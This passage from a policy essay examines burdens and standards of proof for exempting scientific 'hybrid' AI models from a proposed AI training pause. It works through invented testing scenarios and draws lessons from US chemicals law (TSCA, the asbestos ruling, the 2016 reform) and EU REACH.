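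Lawyers also split the burden of proof in two. The burden of production is the duty to supply evidence, and whoever bears the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence is inconclusive. One party can carry both, but the rules of a pause could separate them. For example, they could require every developer to hand over its data and checkpoints, but let the training continue unless officials showed that the model was general.

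### When the strict default is more lenient

Suppose officials can estimate the probability p that a proposed model would be dangerously general. One government restricts models by default but allows any model whose developer shows at least a 30 per cent chance that it is not dangerously general, so it blocks only models with p above 70 per cent. Another government exempts models by default but lets its regulator block any model with p above 5 per cent. A model with p at 20 per cent could go ahead under the first government but not the second, even though the first has the stricter default.

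A demanding standard of proof can also make an exemption almost unconditional. If a regulator had to prove beyond reasonable doubt, before training, that a model would be general, it would almost never succeed, because nobody can predict capabilities that well. The EU's demanding standard has the opposite effect because it falls on providers, who must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the largest models are among the most advanced.

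If there is no evidence, the standard of proof makes no difference. The default then applies, unless the rules on silence override it.

A presumption of restriction would be a poor rule for a pause if developers only had to prove narrowness before release. A developer could train whatever it liked, and somebody could steal the finished model, or the developer could use it privately, before officials had seen it. Because a training run may last only a few months, whether it can continue during an appeal may matter more than who wins. In MIRI's earlier draft, only governments can appeal against delays, so a laboratory would need its own government to take up its case.

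### How sure officials should be

Officials can make two kinds of mistake. They can block a model that would have been harmless, at a cost C, or allow one that is dangerously general, with a harm H. If they block a model, they expect to lose (1 − p)C, because blocking is a mistake only when the model is harmless. If they allow it, they expect to lose pH. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

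pH > (1 − p)C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + H).

If exempting a dangerous model is as bad as blocking a harmless one, officials should block a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous. If it is 9 times as bad, they should block a model when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent, and a developer would have to show that its model was at least 99 per cent likely to be harmless.

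People on both sides could accept this formula and still disagree about nearly every model, because they would put different numbers into it. Scher and colleagues treat H as very large. They point out that governments take strict precautions, in the nuclear industry for example, against risks hundreds of times less likely than a 10 per cent chance of extinction.

But H is only the harm from wrongly allowing one more model, which they do not estimate. Suppose that blocking a useful drug-discovery model would cost 80 lives. If allowing a dangerous one raised the chance of human extinction by one in a million, the expected loss among 8 billion people would be 8,000 lives, and the line would be

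80 / (80 + 8,000) ≈ 1 per cent.

If it raised the chance by only one in a billion, the expected loss would be 8 lives and the line would be about 91 per cent. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two figures. Also counting the generations that extinction would prevent would make H far larger in both cases.

The disagreement about p is easier to narrow, since p varies from model to model. It is close to zero for a genome model like Evo 2. A repeat of Intern-S1 would almost certainly be general, but it might be dangerous only if it were much more capable than the models anyone can already download, so its p could still be low. A single estimate for all hybrid models would hide these differences.

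### One hundred projects and twenty tests

The formula assumes that officials must decide on what they already know. They can also test models, though probably not all of them.

Suppose laboratories propose 100 hybrid projects, 10 of which would produce dangerously general models. Officials have a test that catches 80 per cent of general models and clears 90 per cent of narrow ones, but they can test only 20 projects, chosen at random. On average, these include 18 narrow models and 2 general ones, and the test clears 16.2 narrow models (18 × 0.9) and 0.4 general ones (2 × 0.2).

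Under presumed restriction, only the cleared models go ahead. Under presumed exemption, officials stop only the models that fail, an average of 1.8 narrow models and 1.6 general ones. If officials could test all 100 models, the two defaults would give the same result, because every model would either pass or fail.

The last two columns of this table add up the cost of both kinds of mistake, ignoring the cost of testing:

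| Rule | Narrow models allowed | General models allowed | Cost if H = 5C | Cost if H = 99C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presumed restricted, 20 tested | 16.2 | 0.4 | 75.8C | 113.4C |
| Presumed exempt, 20 tested | 88.2 | 8.4 | 43.8C | 833.4C |
| Either default, all 100 tested | 81 | 2 | 19C | 207C |
| No hybrid models allowed | 0 | 0 | 90C | 90C |

If allowing a dangerous model is only five times as bad as losing a useful one, exempting hybrid models by default is better than restricting them, and testing them all is better still. If it is 99 times as bad, exemption is by far the worst rule and allowing no hybrid models is the best. Of the 83 models that pass the test, two (2.4 per cent) are general, which is above the 1 per cent limit, so by their own formula officials should not let a model go ahead just because it passed.

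To bring the figure below 1 per cent, the test would have to catch about 92 per cent of general models. Alternatively, officials could require each model to pass two equally good tests that made unrelated mistakes. That would allow 72.9 narrow models and 0.4 general ones, for a loss of 56.7C. Real tests for narrowness are probably worse than this invented one, so a presumption that developers could rebut with weak evidence would not give people who think H is very large the protection they want. They should favour a flat ban until the tests improve.

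The default also affects whether developers benefit from more government inspectors. If models are restricted by default, an untested model can't go ahead, so developers benefit from having more inspectors. But if models are exempt by default, developers whose models might not pass testing benefit from having fewer.

### American chemicals law before 2016

American law on industrial chemicals has shifted the burden of proof over time, so it offers some evidence of what such a shift does. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk. The original act left most of the burden of proving that risk to the agency.

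Stephenson (2009), in *Chemical Regulation*, described the results to Congress for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies. EPA often needed evidence about a chemical already on the market before it could order a company to test it. It had to find that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. It also had to show either that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that companies made a lot of it and exposure could be substantial.

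About 62,000 chemicals were on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979. By 2009, it had required tests of about 200, or 0.3 per cent. Each testing rule could take two to ten years to finish, not counting the tests themselves. According to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1991), EPA had received results for only 22 chemicals in the Act's first 15 years and had assessed 13 of them. As of 2009, it had issued rules to control only five existing chemicals.

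The Act was also lenient towards new chemicals. A company had to notify EPA 90 days before making one, but could then go ahead unless the agency found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. Stephenson reports that 85 per cent of these notices contained no health or safety data. Some tests cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and took more than a year, so companies had little reason to run them.

If a pause presumed hybrid models exempt, officials could easily end up needing evidence of general capability before they could ask for training data or checkpoints, and they would then never examine most models. They could avoid this by making developers produce the evidence (the burden of production), even if officials still had to prove that a model should be restricted (the burden of persuasion).

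### The asbestos ruling

EPA's attempt to ban asbestos shows how strongly a strict standard of proof can protect a presumption. Asbestos was already known to cause cancer. The agency spent ten years on its rule, and a panel reviewed more than 100 studies. In 1989 EPA banned nearly all uses in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on how it counted future benefits, and would cost $450 million to $800 million.

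In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of EPA's asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic. But the Toxic Substances Control Act told EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and they read this as placing a heavier burden on the agency when it wanted a ban. EPA had to show that each milder option, such as warning labels or limits on use, would not give adequate protection. It had compared the ban only to having no further regulation, and had not calculated what the options in between would achieve.

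The court also criticised EPA's figures. The ban on asbestos pipe, for example, would have saved about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million. EPA had refused to consider the dangers of asbestos substitutes, some of which also cause cancer.

Nakayama (1992) defended the decision as an example of judges preventing wasteful regulation. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a dead letter after EPA's failure to ban asbestos. Both may be right. The court had good reasons to want a better analysis of asbestos pipe, but the burden it described was so heavy that EPA completed no further bans or limits under the same section of the Act for at least 18 years.

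A regulator under the same burden could not stop a hybrid model just by showing that the model was probably general. The regulator would also have to show that monitoring the run, limiting the model's outputs and restricting its release would all be inadequate. This requirement resembles the least-restrictive-means test in human rights law and could make the presumed exemption nearly unconditional.

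The Fifth Circuit also rejected EPA's argument that a ban on products without substitutes was not so harsh because companies could apply for a waiver. The court said that a waiver "shifts the burden" to the applicant, so EPA could not use it to lighten its own burden. Similarly, a government could not fairly defend a weakly justified ban on hybrid models by pointing out that laboratories may apply for a carve-out.

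### What changed when the burden moved

The European Union moved much of the burden to companies with its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007. Companies that make or import more than a set quantity of a chemical must supply information about its effects, whether or not regulators already suspect it of causing harm. By the last main registration deadline, in 2018, companies had registered more than 20,000 substances. This figure is not directly comparable with the 200 tested in the United States, because companies could register a chemical using existing studies or data on similar chemicals.

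Under REACH, the burden of persuasion depends on the chemical. For chemicals of very high concern, a company must show that it can adequately control the risks, or that the benefits outweigh them and there is no suitable alternative. For most other chemicals, regulators must identify an unacceptable risk before they can restrict them. A pause could copy this by requiring evidence from every hybrid project but making developers prove their case only if the model resembled a powerful general one.

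The United States changed its own law in 2016. Since then, a company can't make a new chemical until EPA has decided whether it is safe, so silence now means that the company has to wait. According to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*, the agency had previously made a formal decision on about 20 per cent of new chemicals. It now has to decide on all of them. By April 2025 it had completed 2,267 reviews under the new rules:

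| Result | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed without restrictions | 777 | 34% |
| Allowed with restrictions | 1,001 | 44% |
| Prohibited, or blocked until tested | 23 | 1% |
| Withdrawn by the company | 466 | 21% |

EPA almost never blocked a notice, and a court later cancelled nine of the 23 orders in the third row. The new default may still have mattered. Companies withdrew about 20 times as many notices as EPA blocked, perhaps partly because they expected to lose or were tired of waiting. They also filed fewer notices, 450 in the 2017 financial year and 192 in 2024, though the figures do not show how much of the fall was due to the reform.

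The clearest drawback was delay. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency typically met the 90-day limit less than 10 per cent of the time. The American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026) counts 453 new chemicals under review in May 2026, of which 416 were past the deadline and 307 had waited more than a year. The Council represents chemical companies and wants faster approvals, but the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) also describes a backlog of 571 submissions in June.

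EPA mainly blames a lack of staff and money. The reform let it charge companies fees to cover up to a quarter of its costs, but EPA told GAO that fees under its 2018 rule covered only about 13 per cent of its estimated costs, and that the estimate was too low. Its authority to charge fees was due to expire in September 2026. In November, Aidala (2026, *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*) thought Congress might still renew it before the session ended.

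Others blame the standard of proof. Richard Engler, who spoke for an industry coalition at a Senate hearing in March 2026, argued that EPA restricts the vast majority of new chemicals because the Act covers any chemical that "may present" an unreasonable risk. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* reports his evidence and that of Michal Freedhoff, a former head of EPA's chemicals office, who said that about 25 per cent of the agency's staff had left in the past year and that it could not carry out changes without more resources.

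Republican drafts in Congress would change this standard. According to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Releases Discussion Draft Of Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026), EPA could find that a new chemical may present an unreasonable risk only if the harm was "more likely than not". Companies would still generally need a decision before starting production, but many more would probably get a favourable one.

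EPA still bears a heavy burden of proof for existing chemicals, even though the 2016 reform removed the "least burdensome" requirement. In September 2026, the Fifth Circuit cancelled EPA's restrictions on methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers, partly because it found the evidence insufficient. National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA* says the agency had worked on them for ten years. Rules on who may sue can also decide a case before the court considers the evidence. Two months after the methylene chloride decision, the same court left a new asbestos rule in place without deciding whether it was lawful, because none of the challengers had proved that they were entitled to sue.

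Chemicals are an imperfect comparison, because toxicologists have established tests for many kinds of harm and nobody has an equivalent test for how narrow an AI model is. An AI regulator that had to approve every hybrid model would probably take longer than EPA on each difficult case. But it might have far fewer cases, because most scientific models are too small for a pause to affect.

### Setting the default by base model or size

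A pause could use different defaults for different hybrid models, presuming a model restricted if it started from a powerful general language model and exempt otherwise.

In the example with 100 projects, suppose that 30 start from a general base model and that these include 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. Officials restrict the 30 by default, exempt the other 70, and use all 20 tests on the 30. On average, they correctly clear 12.6 narrow models and wrongly clear 1.2 dangerous ones. Including the exempt group, 81.6 narrow models and 2.2 dangerous ones go ahead. Testing all 100 would give almost the same result but take five times as many tests.

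The result depends on an invented assumption about how well base models predict whether a model is general. This rule would keep officials from wasting tests on models that are unlikely to be general, but it would miss a general model trained from scratch. It would also burden projects like ether0, which lost general abilities in training.

Officials could set the default by training size instead. EPA has a faster procedure for companies that make no more than 10,000 kilograms of a new chemical a year, though it must still find that the chemical will not pose an unreasonable risk. Between the reform and April 2025, it completed 2,499 applications for this and similar exemptions and granted 79 per cent of them. A low-volume exemption covers only the company that applied, and any other manufacturer must file its own notice. A pause could adopt the same condition, so that nobody else could use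 a laboratory's exemption to train its model further.

A size limit would spare small laboratories the burden of proof, but quantity is a better guide to risk for chemicals than for AI training. Making less of a substance usually means that fewer people are exposed to it. A powerful base model, however, can remain just as general after a small amount of further training, and developers can split a large project into small ones to stay under the limit.

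### Approval in stages

Another compromise could follow EPA's approach to some of the 1,001 chemicals it allowed with restrictions. The agency lets a company start production under conditions while it gathers more information. A laboratory could similarly begin an approved run with part of its computation, submit a checkpoint for testing, and receive the rest if the model still looked narrow.

Officials would then have some evidence from the training itself before they approved the whole run. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also lets them approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, so the laboratory would not have to stop and ask permission for each one.

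Testing a run more often catches more general models but also interrupts more narrow ones. Suppose officials test a run three times, and each test has a 50 per cent chance of catching a general model and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly flagging a narrow one. If the mistakes are independent, a general model has a 12.5 per cent chance (0.5³) of passing all three tests, but about 27 per cent of narrow models (1 − 0.9³) are flagged at least once. When a test flags a run, officials should therefore halt it briefly and look more closely before deciding whether to cancel it.

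Staged approval would not help with abilities that appear after the last checkpoint, for example when a developer merges several models. It would also do little if the laboratory had poor security, since a thief could take a partly trained model and finish training it elsewhere.

### Approved methods

Officials could also publish a list of training methods and let laboratories use any of them without a separate decision. A team would then know before it applied for funding whether it could train its model, and officials would only have to check that it had followed a listed method.

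For this to work, each entry on the list would have to specify the training algorithm, the base model, the kinds of data (which distinguished TxGemma's two versions), the form of the output and the amount of computation. One entry might cover protein models trained from scratch that read short descriptions and output only sequences.

A list's main weakness is that it favours methods people already use. A chemist with a better idea would have to wait for approval from officials who had little evidence about it. Regular additions would help. EPA keeps a list of accepted ways to test chemicals without animals, and Beveridge & Diamond report that in June 2026 it added 13 methods and invited nominations by email. An AI regulator could also take nominations, and could publish a list of accepted tests for narrowness so that developers knew what evidence would count.

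A list would not stop a developer from combining approved steps into something more general. Officials could limit this by treating any further training of an approved model as a new project.

### Exemptions that expire

An exemption can become outdated. Better algorithms may let a training run of the same size produce a much more capable model, or testers may find abilities that earlier tests missed. If exemptions expired after two years, officials could reconsider each one without first proving that something had gone wrong. The developer would have to show that the original reasons still applied.

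American chemicals law puts a time limit on a different kind of protection, confidentiality. Companies can ask EPA not to disclose information about their chemicals, but under the 2016 reform these confidentiality claims generally expire after ten years. National Law Review's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the first have begun to expire and that EPA is warning the companies in advance.

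Restrictions can expire too. The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lets the head of its agency change the training thresholds immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The head can therefore respond quickly to a new method but can't impose a permanent restriction alone.

However, renewals would take up testing capacity. If officials could test 20 models a year and had exempted 40 for two years each, renewals would use all of that capacity. Officials would also need a rule for exemptions that expired before they finished the renewal tests. If the exemption lapsed, a laboratory could lose its permission because of the officials' backlog, and if it continued, the expiry date would have little effect.

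An expiry date works best on permission to keep training a model, or to run one that stays on the developer's own computers. It would have no effect on a model whose parameters were already public, so officials would have to be satisfied with the evidence before the model was released.
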